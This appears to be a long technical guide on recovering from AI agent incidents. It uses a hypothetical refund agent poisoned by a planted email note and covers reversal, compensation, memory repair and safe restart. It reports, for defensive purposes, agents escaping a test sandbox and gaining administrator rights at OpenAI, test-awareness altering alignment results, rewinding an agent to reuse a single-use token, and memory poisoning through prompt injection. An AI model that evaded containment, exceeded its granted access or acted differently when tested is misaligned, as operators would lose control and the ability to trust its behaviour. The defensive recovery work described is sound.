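Running the model again requires the same version, which the provider may have withdrawn. The retailer can still re-execute the harness without calling any model, as Liu and Lu did with runs from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Running a newer model on the old history shows only whether the new model would make the same mistake. The retailer should therefore find out when its provider will withdraw each version and run its experiments before then. If the model's weights are downloadable, the retailer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

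An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests. If the refund agent noticed that the payment tool was a substitute, it might stop paying false refunds whether or not the note was there, and staff would wrongly conclude that the note wasn't the cause. The runs with the original history help to detect this. Since 17 of those 20 failed, awareness of the test can't have suppressed the behaviour in most of them.

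Editing the agent's own earlier messages carries another risk, because the agent may notice the change. The UK AI Security Institute describes research on whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their messages. When researchers asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted answers that went against its preferences in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back towards their usual behaviour. Removing a customer note before the agent has read it leaves the agent's own messages unchanged, so it is a safer experiment than forcing the agent to take an action it did not choose.

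## Reversing effects on outside systems

Staff replay the refund agent's run with harmless substitutes for its tools, but the original run used the real ones. In 15 minutes, the agent paid 300 false refunds worth $12,000 and emailed each customer saying the money was on its way. How much the retailer can reverse depends on the kind of action and how soon staff act.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions by what anyone can do about them afterwards:

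| Class | What is possible afterwards | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | The action changed nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order |
| Exactly reversible | A second action restores the earlier state | Marking an order as refunded |
| Compensable | A second action makes the result acceptable, but at a cost or with traces left behind | Sending an email, which a later email can correct |
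| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

An action's class can change within hours. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds, and refunds belong in it. The retailer can cancel a refund while the payment provider lists it as pending, but not after it settles and the money is in the customer's account.

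Whether an effect can be reversed or compensated for also depends on the operator's tools and rights. Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible, but a retailer that may charge the customer's card again can compensate for one. Zhai and colleagues also argue that a better model cannot make an agent's past actions easier to undo. Operators can do that only by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an action or leaving irreversible steps until the end of a task.

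### Why restoring the agent reverses nothing

Many agent frameworks can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. If staff load the refund agent's checkpoint from just before the first false refund, the last 15 minutes disappear from its context, but the provider's ledger still shows 300 payments and the customers still have their emails.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

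The same researchers used a language model to review 95 failed runs. In its assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, while in 56 others the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, which seldom change anything outside the agent, so restoring state is probably enough in a smaller share of failures among agents that make payments.

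Distributed systems engineers call this the output commit problem. A program can recover from a crash by returning to a checkpoint, but that doesn't bring back the notes a cash machine has already paid out. The usual solution is to delay each output until the program has saved enough to reconstruct the state that led to it. This delay often lasts only milliseconds.

This method protects against losing a correct state in a crash. The refund agent kept its state, but that state contained a false note. Saving it before every payment would have recorded the 300 false refunds without preventing them. Someone or something also has to check an agent's output before it leaves.

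### Compensating in reverse order

If the outputs have already left, the retailer needs compensating actions, which are new actions that cancel the effects of earlier ones. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to use them, called the saga. A saga divides a long job into short steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

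The order of reversal matters because an agent's later actions can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a store account for a customer and then pays $40 of credit into it, closing the account first might leave staff unable to withdraw the credit.

The designers of a saga must know the steps in advance and write a compensating action for each, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Kang and colleagues describe two systems that handle this differently. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in computer systems, keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out. An "undo agent" reverts those actions if a measure of the fault's severity shows that the repair has made matters worse.

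Both systems need a sign that something has failed. The refund agent's payments all succeeded, so neither system would have started reversing them until staff declared the run a failure. A model that writes the compensating actions may also repeat the agent's original mistake.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six models in each. The agents' average task score rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the retailer, it fell with five of the six models, in one case from 0.383 to 0.193. The simplified version may not perform like SagaLLM itself, and the scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the method prevented.

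An operator must also decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Their rule is to find the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact reversal, keep everything before it, and redo the rest. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps. For the retailer, a similar rule would leave the morning's genuine refunds alone and start with the first false one.

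### Recovering the 300 refunds

| Effect | Number | Value | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending refunds | 240 | $9,600 | Cancel them before they settle |
| Settled refunds | 60 | $2,400 | Make a new charge, or ask the customer to return the money |
| Emails | 300 | – | Send a correction |

The retailer should cancel the payments before correcting the emails, although a strict saga would correct each email first because the agent sent it last. Only the payments have a deadline, and staff can't write an accurate correction until they know whether the cancellation worked.

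A clerk who takes two minutes per cancellation would need eight hours to cancel all 240 false refunds. If ten of the refunds settled every minute, none would be left to cancel after 24 minutes. A script that cancels one a second would finish in four minutes. It should work from the list of false refunds that staff drew up by comparing the ledger with genuine requests, because cancelling everything the agent paid in those 15 minutes would also stop about 30 refunds that the retailer owes. Testing the script on five refunds first is sensible.

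The provider may confirm a cancellation, report that the refund has already settled, or not answer. When it doesn't answer, staff should look up the refund's status before doing anything else. If they assume the cancellation failed and charge the customer instead, she could lose $40 of her own money. Each new charge also needs an idempotency key built from the refund's identifier. Otherwise, restarting a script that crashed halfway through could charge some customers twice.

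The 60 settled refunds are harder to recover. A new charge may need the customer's consent, and the customer can dispute it. Charging all 60 customers would recover at most $2,400. If each customer is worth $200 in future profit, losing 12 of them over an unexpected charge would cost as much. Politely asking customers to return the money is safer, although some will keep it, and the retailer might reasonably write off the whole sum.

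Staff should keep the false payments in the accounts and enter the cancellations and charges beside them. Deleting the original entries would make the totals look right but remove evidence of what happened.

The corrections need at least two versions, because "we have cancelled your refund" would be true for 240 customers but false for the 60 who already have the money. Even an accurate correction doesn't undo a purchase that a customer may have made because she expected the $40, and staff may decide to let her keep the refund.

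### When a restored agent pays twice

Restoring a checkpoint can also add to the harm, because the agent loses its record of what it did after that point. If the retailer restores the refund agent and puts it back to work, and the agent relies on its own memory to track which requests it has paid, it will pay the 30 or so genuine refunds from those 15 minutes a second time, at a cost of $1,200.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments in ordinary programs, which resend the same request with the same key after a crash. But an agent's model generates the request again. If it also generates the key, the second request may have a different one, in which case the provider will treat it as a new payment.

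*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to a payee and then crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a new reference number, so the payee receives $1,000 in total. A dishonest payee who can make the agent crash could exploit this. The bank's records would show two transfers that each look legitimate.

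The researchers reproduced the fault using a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. Restoring the checkpoint therefore caused the duplicates, but the trials don't measure how often this happens in practice, because they used a single model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment.

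User reports suggest that side effects from repeated or rewound tool calls are a common problem. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found at least 45 such reports, with at least one for each tool. CrewAI users saw emails go out twice, and retries in n8n led to repeated charges. Undoing one agent's work in Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its framework that rewinding an agent can't undo effects on outside systems.

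Building the key from the order number also avoids most of these duplicates, as long as the gateway builds it and the model never does. Staff should find out how long the provider stores each key. If it deletes keys after a day, an agent restored from a two-day-old checkpoint can still pay twice. Staff should also test how the provider handles a known key sent with a different amount.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back authority that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who has a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, in the form of a token meant to work once. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In their tests, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted both attempts to reuse a token, while a service that kept a record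 of used tokens refused every attempt.

That record has to be stored where a restore won't overwrite it. If the retailer restored the payment tool's database along with the refund agent, it would lose the list of approvals the agent had already used. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, reported a similar problem in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore from a snapshot.

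ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, would stand between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded response and nothing runs again.
- If the call differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone or something explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
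- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

This would work with tools that have no field for an idempotency key, such as email. Zheng and colleagues have tested the faults but haven't yet built the remedy, and they warn that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived. For example, if a customer were owed a second refund of $40, the model might mistake it for a repeat of the first. The agent would then receive the old confirmation, and the customer wouldn't get the second refund. For payments, a fixed rule based on order numbers is more predictable.

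### Holding effects until someone has checked them

Compensation always comes after the harm. The alternative is to keep effects inside the platform until they pass a check. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built software that does this for a whole task at a time:

1. While the agent works, its changes to files go into a separate copy, and its emails, payments and other outside actions go into an outbox.
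2. The software records which earlier results each change or action drew on.
3. Before anything takes effect, it checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
4. If the task passes, the software applies the changes and releases the outbox. If it fails, the software discards both.

Checking the whole task catches harm that isn't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team on call. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may contain the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and hold it before it is sent.

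Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a harmful action. Without protection, all 45 harmful actions went through. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after they had taken effect. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss some harm in other workflows.

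In the same tests, Cordon caused a moderate delay when people approved every risky action. The average task took 31.4 seconds, including the time spent waiting for them, instead of 25.6. When they rejected every risky action, it took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. Cordon reduced the model's token use by about a quarter. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, but Chen and colleagues give no times for those. The approvals could be a bigger burden than the delay. When people approved everything, there was one approval per workflow, and at that rate the refund agent's normal work would need 120 an hour.

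A held action also can't return a real result. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel for the same dates needs the result of the flight booking before it books the hotel. Some actions therefore have to take effect at once, and the operator still needs compensating actions for those. Cordon works only for tools that send their effects through it. Once it has released an effect, it can only keep a record for whoever has to compensate. After a crash, Cordon resends a released action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

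The refund agent exposes another limit. If each refund is a separate task, each may pass the check on its own, and the harm is visible only across hundreds of them. A timed hold helps here. Suppose the gateway keeps every refund for *H* minutes, and staff stop the agent and empty the hold *T* minutes after the first false refund. Only the refunds from the first *T* − *H* minutes get out, so the loss is

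$800 × (*T* − *H*), or nothing if *H* is at least *T*.

In this incident *T* was 15. A ten-minute hold would have cut the loss from $12,000 to $4,000, and a 15-minute hold would have prevented it. A ten-minute hold would keep about 20 honest customers waiting at any moment, but few would notice because refunds often take days to arrive anyway. The same hold could cover the emails, where it would be even more useful because the retailer can't cancel an email once it has been sent.

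POLAR takes a stricter approach and blocks an action before it runs unless it can find a way to undo it. People score in advance how well each action reverses another, from zero to one, and POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. They rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on the airline's tasks, but fell for five of the six on the retailer's. Kang and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the method may fit some kinds of business better than others. They give effects on outside parties a score of zero, so the retailer's refund agent couldn't email anyone if the retailer classed emails that way.

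The retailer will probably want to hold payments and emails, which can wait, and prepare compensating actions for bookings and stock orders, which often have to go through immediately. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record, should wait for a person's approval.

Research offers little help with the choice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory, permissions and other state between tasks. Only 27 of them, about 6 per cent, had any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on that state, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what it cost. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but it searched specifically for work on rollback, so such work is probably overrepresented in its sample.

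### When only the affected person can repair the harm

Suppose the refund agent had also emailed one customer's address and order history to another customer. The retailer can ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't make the recipient forget the address. Only the customer whose address was sent knows whether the disclosure puts her in danger and what precautions she should take. If an agent exposes a password that a customer also uses on other sites, only the customer can change it there. In such cases, the retailer can help most by telling the affected people quickly.

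A good notice covers what happened and when, which of the recipient's records were involved, what the retailer has already done, and what she should do now. It also gives her a way to confirm that it is genuine, such as a phone number she can find independently on the retailer's website, because criminals may send false notices after an incident. A person should approve the text and the recipients, and the refund agent shouldn't write or send the notice.

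Staff often have to choose between a prompt notice and a complete one. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before its investigation was complete. That was reasonable, since someone who has to replace a stolen credential doesn't need to know who took it. The retailer can send what it knows on the first day and say when it will write again. Privacy law may also set a deadline. In the European Union, an organisation generally has 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

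NIST, NSA and CISA put coordination with affected parties first among their practices for reporting. They also advise organisations to set up channels in advance for outsiders to report a control incident and for affected third parties to send information. For the retailer, this could be a monitored address that reaches the staff on duty. A customer who asks why she has received $40 may then alert staff to a fault that their alarms missed.

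Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". There are good reasons to agree. The practices are voluntary, so they give an affected person no right to be notified. A victim may also not know which organisation to contact. A reporting channel at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face while it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

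The definition of a control incident has another gap because it excludes prompt injection. If the agent disclosed a customer's address, the customer would need the same notice whether or not a planted instruction caused the disclosure.

In the agencies' defence, they wrote the document for operators, and other guidance already covers organisations under attack. An operator that followed the practices would also find and stop its agents sooner, which helps potential victims more than a prompt apology does. Still, the retailer should decide whom to notify based on what happened to each party, whatever the cause.

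## Repairing shared memory and work that other agents built on

The refund agent also left behind notes that other agents rely on, and cancelling the payments does not correct those notes or the records based on them. Investigators have already traced one false refund to a customer note that the agent wrote six days earlier, after reading an email from outside the company. Suppose they search its notes from those six days and find 40 that wrongly record a debt to a customer. Other agents read 12 of the 40, and five of those readings led to new records, such as a store credit.

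The retailer can't count on the other agents to notice the error. Wang and colleagues reviewed 95 failed runs by groups of agents and found that 72 per cent contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on that evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of all 95 runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

### Rolling everyone back

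Engineers of distributed systems have long had to repair groups of programs that exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides recovery methods into those that rely only on checkpoints and those that also log events.

With checkpoints alone, one program's rollback can force others to roll back. If a sender returns to a state before it sent a message, but the receiver keeps the message, the system contains a message that nobody sent. A set of checkpoints is consistent if it contains no such message. The receiver therefore has to go back too, which may undo messages that it sent to others. Engineers call this chain the domino effect. Suppose the refund agent writes a false note one morning:

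| Agent | What happened | Has to return to |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Saved its state at 9:00 and wrote the note at 9:10 | 9:00 |
| Delivery agent | Saved at 8:50, sent the stock agent a message at 9:05 and read the note at 9:20 | 8:50 |
| Stock agent | Saved at 8:30 and read the delivery agent's message at 9:07 | 8:30 |

The stock agent goes back furthest, although it never saw the note and the message it read was correct.

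Coordinated checkpoints prevent the chain of rollbacks. All the agents save their state as one consistent set, so no agent has to go back further than the latest good set. But they must all return to that set, and because the first false note is six days old, 200 agents would lose six days of work.

Logging avoids much of that loss after a crash, because a program can replay the messages it received. Replay assumes that the messages were right, so if the delivery agent replays its log, it reads the false note again.

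### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a method for correcting the past and then keeping what people did afterwards. They tested it on an email service:

1. During normal operation, software in front of the mail server records every user's request, and the storage system takes regular snapshots.
2. To rewind, the operator restores the whole system to a point before the mistake.
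3. To repair, the operator changes whatever needs changing, such as a faulty spam filter.
4. To replay, the software carries out the recorded requests again on the repaired system.

The log records what each user asked for, not what the faulty system did with it, so a message that the bad filter discarded is delivered correctly when the log is replayed.

Users may already have seen results that the replay changes. The software compares each new result with the original. If something a user saw has changed or disappeared, the software usually puts an explanation in her mailbox. If she deleted a message after reading text that has since changed, it can cancel the deletion and let her decide again. It doesn't repeat a request that she saw fail, because she has probably found another way to do what she wanted.

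With a simulated load of 10,000 users, rewinding took about ten minutes, and replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived. At that speed, a platform that rewound six days while new requests kept arriving would need 20 days to catch up. Brown and Patterson expected large improvements in replay speed, because most of the replay time was spent opening and closing connections.

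The retailer could likewise record its customers' requests and replay those instead of its agents' tool calls. But an agent may answer the same request differently the second time, even if nobody has repaired anything. Many customers would then receive explanations for changes that had nothing to do with the false notes.

### Re-running only what depended on the bad action

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, avoid replaying everything. Their system, Retro, repairs a computer after an attack. While the computer runs, Retro records which programs read or changed which files. An administrator then identifies the attacker's first action, and Retro works forwards from it:

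1. It restores whatever the action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
2. It finds the next recorded action that used a restored item.
3. If that action's inputs are effectively the same as before, Retro leaves it alone. Otherwise it restores what the action changed and runs it again with the corrected inputs.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has dealt with every affected action.

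Comparing the inputs avoids most of the repair work. In one test, an attacker had changed the administrator's password. Many programs read the password file, but each usually needs only one line of it. Retro repaired one process and four files, instead of the 430 processes and 274 files it would have repaired without the comparison.

Retro repaired the damage in all ten of the researchers' scenarios. Six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. In one of those last two, the attacker had replaced the login program, so every later login depended on the attack. Retro's recording slowed a conference website by 35 per cent and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that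 extends the method to several machines.

Retro assumes that an action with unchanged inputs would have the same result, and that any action it re-runs will differ only because of the repair. The second assumption caused trouble even with ordinary software. When Retro re-ran the command that had created a legitimate user's account, the command assigned a different user number because the attacker's account no longer occupied one. Retro would then have had to re-run that user's whole session. Kim and colleagues avoided this by making the command try the original number first.

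Agents can produce such differences at almost any step, so the retailer should likewise keep the original result whenever it is still valid.

### Repairing the 40 notes

Staff first hide all 40 notes from every agent while they check them. They then compare each note with the order and payment records, and use the trace to find what each agent that read it did next.

| Item | Number | What the retailer does |
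|---|---|---|
| Notes that contain only the false debt | 36 | Deletes them, keeping a copy as evidence |
| Notes that also contain something true, such as a new address | 4 | Has a person rewrite them |
| Readings that led to no new record | 7 | Leaves them alone, if the reader took no other action because of the note |
| New records that come out the same without the note | 2 | Leaves them alone |
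| New records that come out differently | 2 | Replaces them with the new version |
| A store credit that the customer has spent | 1 | Has a person decide |

Staff sort the five new records by replaying the agents that wrote them, with and without the false notes, as they did with the refund agent. The store credit can't be replaced like a database record, so staff either take a compensating action or decide to let the customer keep it.

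The alternative is to restore all the notes from the previous day's copy. Suppose the 200 agents write 3,000 notes a day, and the refund agent wrote eight of the 40 false notes in the last day. Restoring that copy would remove those eight along with 2,992 others, and leave 32 false notes in place. Restoring a copy from before the outside email would remove all 40, but it would remove six days of notes, 18,000 in all. Neither restore would cancel the store credit, which is in another system.

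Staff can still load an old copy of the store on a separate machine and retrieve the earlier version of any note that the refund agent overwrote. Restoring the whole store makes sense only if the agent changed much of it, or if nobody recorded who wrote what.

### Labels on each entry

Selective repair depends on provenance, a record of where each entry came from. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches to every entry its source, how far to trust that source, who may read the entry, how long it stays valid, and which earlier entries it draws on. When someone retracts an entry, the software follows the links and handles each descendant by type. It revokes conclusions, withholds summaries until someone rebuilds them, and lists actions to reverse or, if they are irreversible, to report.

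In one of their examples, which resembles the retailer's case, a support agent wrongly concludes that an order qualifies for a refund. When that conclusion is retracted, the software withholds the customer's profile, which drew on it, and flags any refund already paid. The software classes each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, so it can't distinguish pending refunds from settled ones.

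Blocking or correcting a false note doesn't repair the five new records that agents derived from it, and repairing derived records is the kind of repair researchers have tested least. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to do it or on what happens when agents start learning again afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, also recommends that the platform stop the same bad content from entering memory again. For the retailer, this means blocking the outside email as well as the notes.

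*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a bad entry before repairing any of it. A rebuilt item returns to service only if it passes a check and every repaired item it needs has also returned. In the paper's comparison, six existing memory systems left between 70 and 94 per cent of the affected items available to agents. *MEMOREPAIR* left none, but this follows from its design and holds only if the provenance is complete.

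If everything is withdrawn, much of it may never return. The method restored between 5 and 45 per cent of the items it classed as repairable. Attempting every repair restored only slightly more, 49 per cent in the best case, and used considerably more resources. The lowest rates came after deletions, because many descendants could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. For the retailer, this is a reason to correct a note where possible instead of only deleting it.

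The label should also name the outside email, not just the agent that wrote the note. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory store containing 30 harmful entries. Removing everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 out of 1 for removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. But the refund agent was a trusted source when it wrote its notes. If the label names only the agent, staff either trust all its notes or, at 15 notes a day, delete 50 sound ones along with the 40 false ones.

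Such details easily disappear when software merges memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on how agents could use it. Storing each memory with a label of its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Even with good labels, it can be unclear what to do with an entry that is partly true. In the *memorywire* test, no automatic method could remove harmful instructions embedded in legitimate entries without destroying good entries, and the software sets these mixed entries aside for a person. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model, and found that selective repair succeeded in 56.1 per cent of the cases where poisoning had worked. Repair failed mainly because harmless memories were lost. It is therefore worth having a clerk review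 the four mixed notes.

### Recomputing only what is now wrong

Many conclusions remain correct after one of their sources turns out to be false. Suppose the delivery agent offers free delivery to any customer whom the retailer owes money or who has spent over $500 this year. A customer who has spent $600 still qualifies even if the record of the retailer's debt to them is false.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had it store conclusions based on them. They later corrected the wrong facts. Leaving the outdated conclusions in memory gave 90.7 per cent accuracy on questions those conclusions affected, and removing them raised this to 99.6 per cent. But only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

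To find that quarter, the researchers had a language model record only the earlier memories that supported each conclusion as it entered memory. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to about half of a corrected fact's descendants but reached at least 95 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with about two-thirds for the same number of links chosen at random. In full runs, the selective links reduced the number of conclusions to recompute by 44 to 57 per cent.

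The saving depends on conclusions having more support than they need. When Chae and colleagues used questions in which every step was essential, nearly every descendant of a changed fact needed repair. They tested false facts, not planted instructions. A model misled by a planted instruction may not list it among its reasons, so the retailer should be more cautious if it suspects prompt injection.

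Other systems apply the same idea to tasks in progress. According to Chae and colleagues, REVISE follows the dependencies between steps when something changes during a task, and GRADE logs those dependencies. Another method keeps any step that still has at least one unaffected source, which is too lenient when a conclusion needs all its sources. For example, if the retailer pays compensation only for a late delivery that also left a debt, it should cancel the payment if the debt turns out to be false, even if the delivery was late.

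### What remains after the memory is clean

Deleting a note from the database doesn't remove it from the context of agents that have already read it. The retailer has to restart each one with a context that leaves the note out, and check that neither the agent's saved conversation nor any memory it was about to write can bring the note back.

The model server may also hold traces of the note, because it saves time by keeping its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations left over from an abandoned part of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open between requests, so the retailer should open a new session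 for each restarted agent.

### When the trail is too wide or runs out

A read log shows that a note entered an agent's context, but not whether it affected what the agent did. Suppose eight agents read the 12 notes, on average three days before the repair, and each agent writes 15 notes a day. If staff count everything those agents wrote afterwards as a descendant, they have 8 × 3 × 15 = 360 notes to check. At two minutes each, that takes 12 hours, and most of the notes will have nothing to do with the refund agent.

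The Retro paper describes the same difficulty with an earlier system, Taser, which followed every link and wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. Configuring Taser to ignore some kinds of link reduced these errors, but it then missed parts of some attacks. The retailer can start with readers that acted on the same customer soon afterwards, accepting that it may miss slower effects.

Summarising memory can mark too much of it as suspect or lose track of its sources. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one suspicious email makes the whole summary suspect. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. If a summary doesn't record its sources, later work can't be traced back to them through it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their software never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded.

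Paraphrase can also hide the connection from a text search. The refund agent writes that the shop owes a customer $40. The delivery agent reads this and records "compensation pending", and a third agent shortens that to "unhappy customer". A search for "owes" or "$40" finds neither of the later notes.

Staff can get around some of this by checking claims instead of tracing them. A program can compare every note about money with the payment records, whoever wrote the note. The payment records can't show whether a customer is unhappy, but the false notes concern at most 40 customers, so a clerk can read everything agents have written about them in the past six days. These checks would still miss errors in reports that combine data from many customers, such as a weekly count of complaints, so staff should rebuild those reports from the corrected records.

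## Returning the agent to service

The retailer has cancelled the pending refunds and corrected the customer notes. The refund agent is still in quarantine, but six clerks are doing its work around the clock, so the retailer no longer loses orders. The main cost of the stoppage is now their wages, about $4,300 a day at $30 an hour each. This gives managers a reason to restart the agent early, so the retailer should set the conditions for its return before anyone asks for an exception.

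### Conditions for return

1. Staff can account for every harmful action.
2. They have found the cause, or a new control limits the harm if it recurs.
3. Tests show that the old credentials fail.
4. The returning agent is a clean rebuild, not the old one resumed.
5. A named person has signed for its return.

The refund agent doesn't yet meet the first condition, because one of the 300 false refunds has no matching call in the gateway's log. If the retailer restarted the agent now and another false refund appeared, staff couldn't tell whether the agent had issued it or someone had used the same unknown route as for the unmatched refund.

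The second condition allows for causes that nobody can isolate. In the replays, the agent failed once even without the false note, so removing the note may not be enough. A gateway rule that blocks any refund without a matching request would limit the harm from causes that staff haven't found.

Staff should rebuild the agent on a new machine with a new identity and new keys, and take its instructions and tool versions from a reviewed source instead of the old agent's disk. The person who signs off on its return to service should not be the manager whose budget pays the clerks. The signed record should also list what is still unknown, so the next responder doesn't assume staff ruled it out.

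In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA list one practice for the recovery stage, which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. Both steps matter, because an operator that only verified its containment might restore limits that had failed, and adding a limit wouldn't show whether the others still worked. The agencies also advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack new controls before relying on them, but to use AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. The retailer could have its staff and a test agent spend a day trying to get a false refund past the new gateway rule, using the payment account from its drills.

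The practice concerns containment, so an operator could follow it and still restart an agent with its original fault. Restarting with the fault may be reasonable for a research agent in a closed environment. The retailer's agent deals with real customers, so the retailer also needs evidence that the agent pays the right refunds.

### What a restart can clear

Restarting a program often works even when nobody knows what went wrong. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) presents a recovery method based on this. The method relies on crash-only software, which operators can safely crash at any time, in whole or in part, because it always recovers quickly. Designers divide the software into small, isolated components, keep all important data in separate stores, and make callers retry if a component is briefly unavailable. An operator can then microreboot a faulty component, which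 means restarting it while the rest of the software keeps running.

The researchers built an online auction site this way and tested it with 500 simulated users. Restarting a single component usually took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. In a test with three planted faults, 11,752 requests failed when the researchers restarted the process each time, and 233 failed when they used microreboots. Microreboots would still have lost fewer requests than process restarts if 98 per cent of the alarms that triggered them had been false.

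Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) point out in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* that recovery can itself fail. They recommend restarting the smallest set of components first, then a larger set if the problem continues. For the auction site in the paper, the recovery software worked up from single components to the operating system. It called a person if none of the restarts helped or if the same failure kept returning.

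An agent's harness suits this method well, because it can keep the agent's context and notes in a database. If the harness hangs, restarting it clears the fault in seconds. But Candea and colleagues warn that the more data designers move out of a component, the less a restart can clean up. When they planted wrong but valid-looking data, someone often had to repair it by hand after the restart. Most of what could make the refund agent pay false refunds lies outside its process:

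| Where the fault lies | What a restart does | What clears the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harness process | Clears a hang or a memory leak | The restart |
| Prompt | Loads the same instructions | Correcting the instructions |
| Memory | Gives the agent the same notes | Repairing the notes and the work based on them |
| Tool | Connects to the same version | Replacing or withdrawing that version |
| Model | Calls the same model | Changing the model, or limiting what the agent can do |

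A cleanly rebuilt agent can pick up the fault again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical attack in which uncleaned agents could pass the fault to rebuilt ones. The retailer should therefore rebuild the agent from its protected backups and clean the shared notes before the new agent reads them.

The auction site's recovery software also counted a restart as successful if the errors stopped. That works for faults that show up at the next request. The refund agent read the outside email six days before it paid its first false refund, so an hour without errors after a restart would be little evidence that the problem was fixed.

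### How OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a damaged server and resumed testing, and its agents got out again within about a day. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and had used an internal server, meant for software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
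| 4 July | The agents' activity makes the server unavailable |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator rights. They take the server offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
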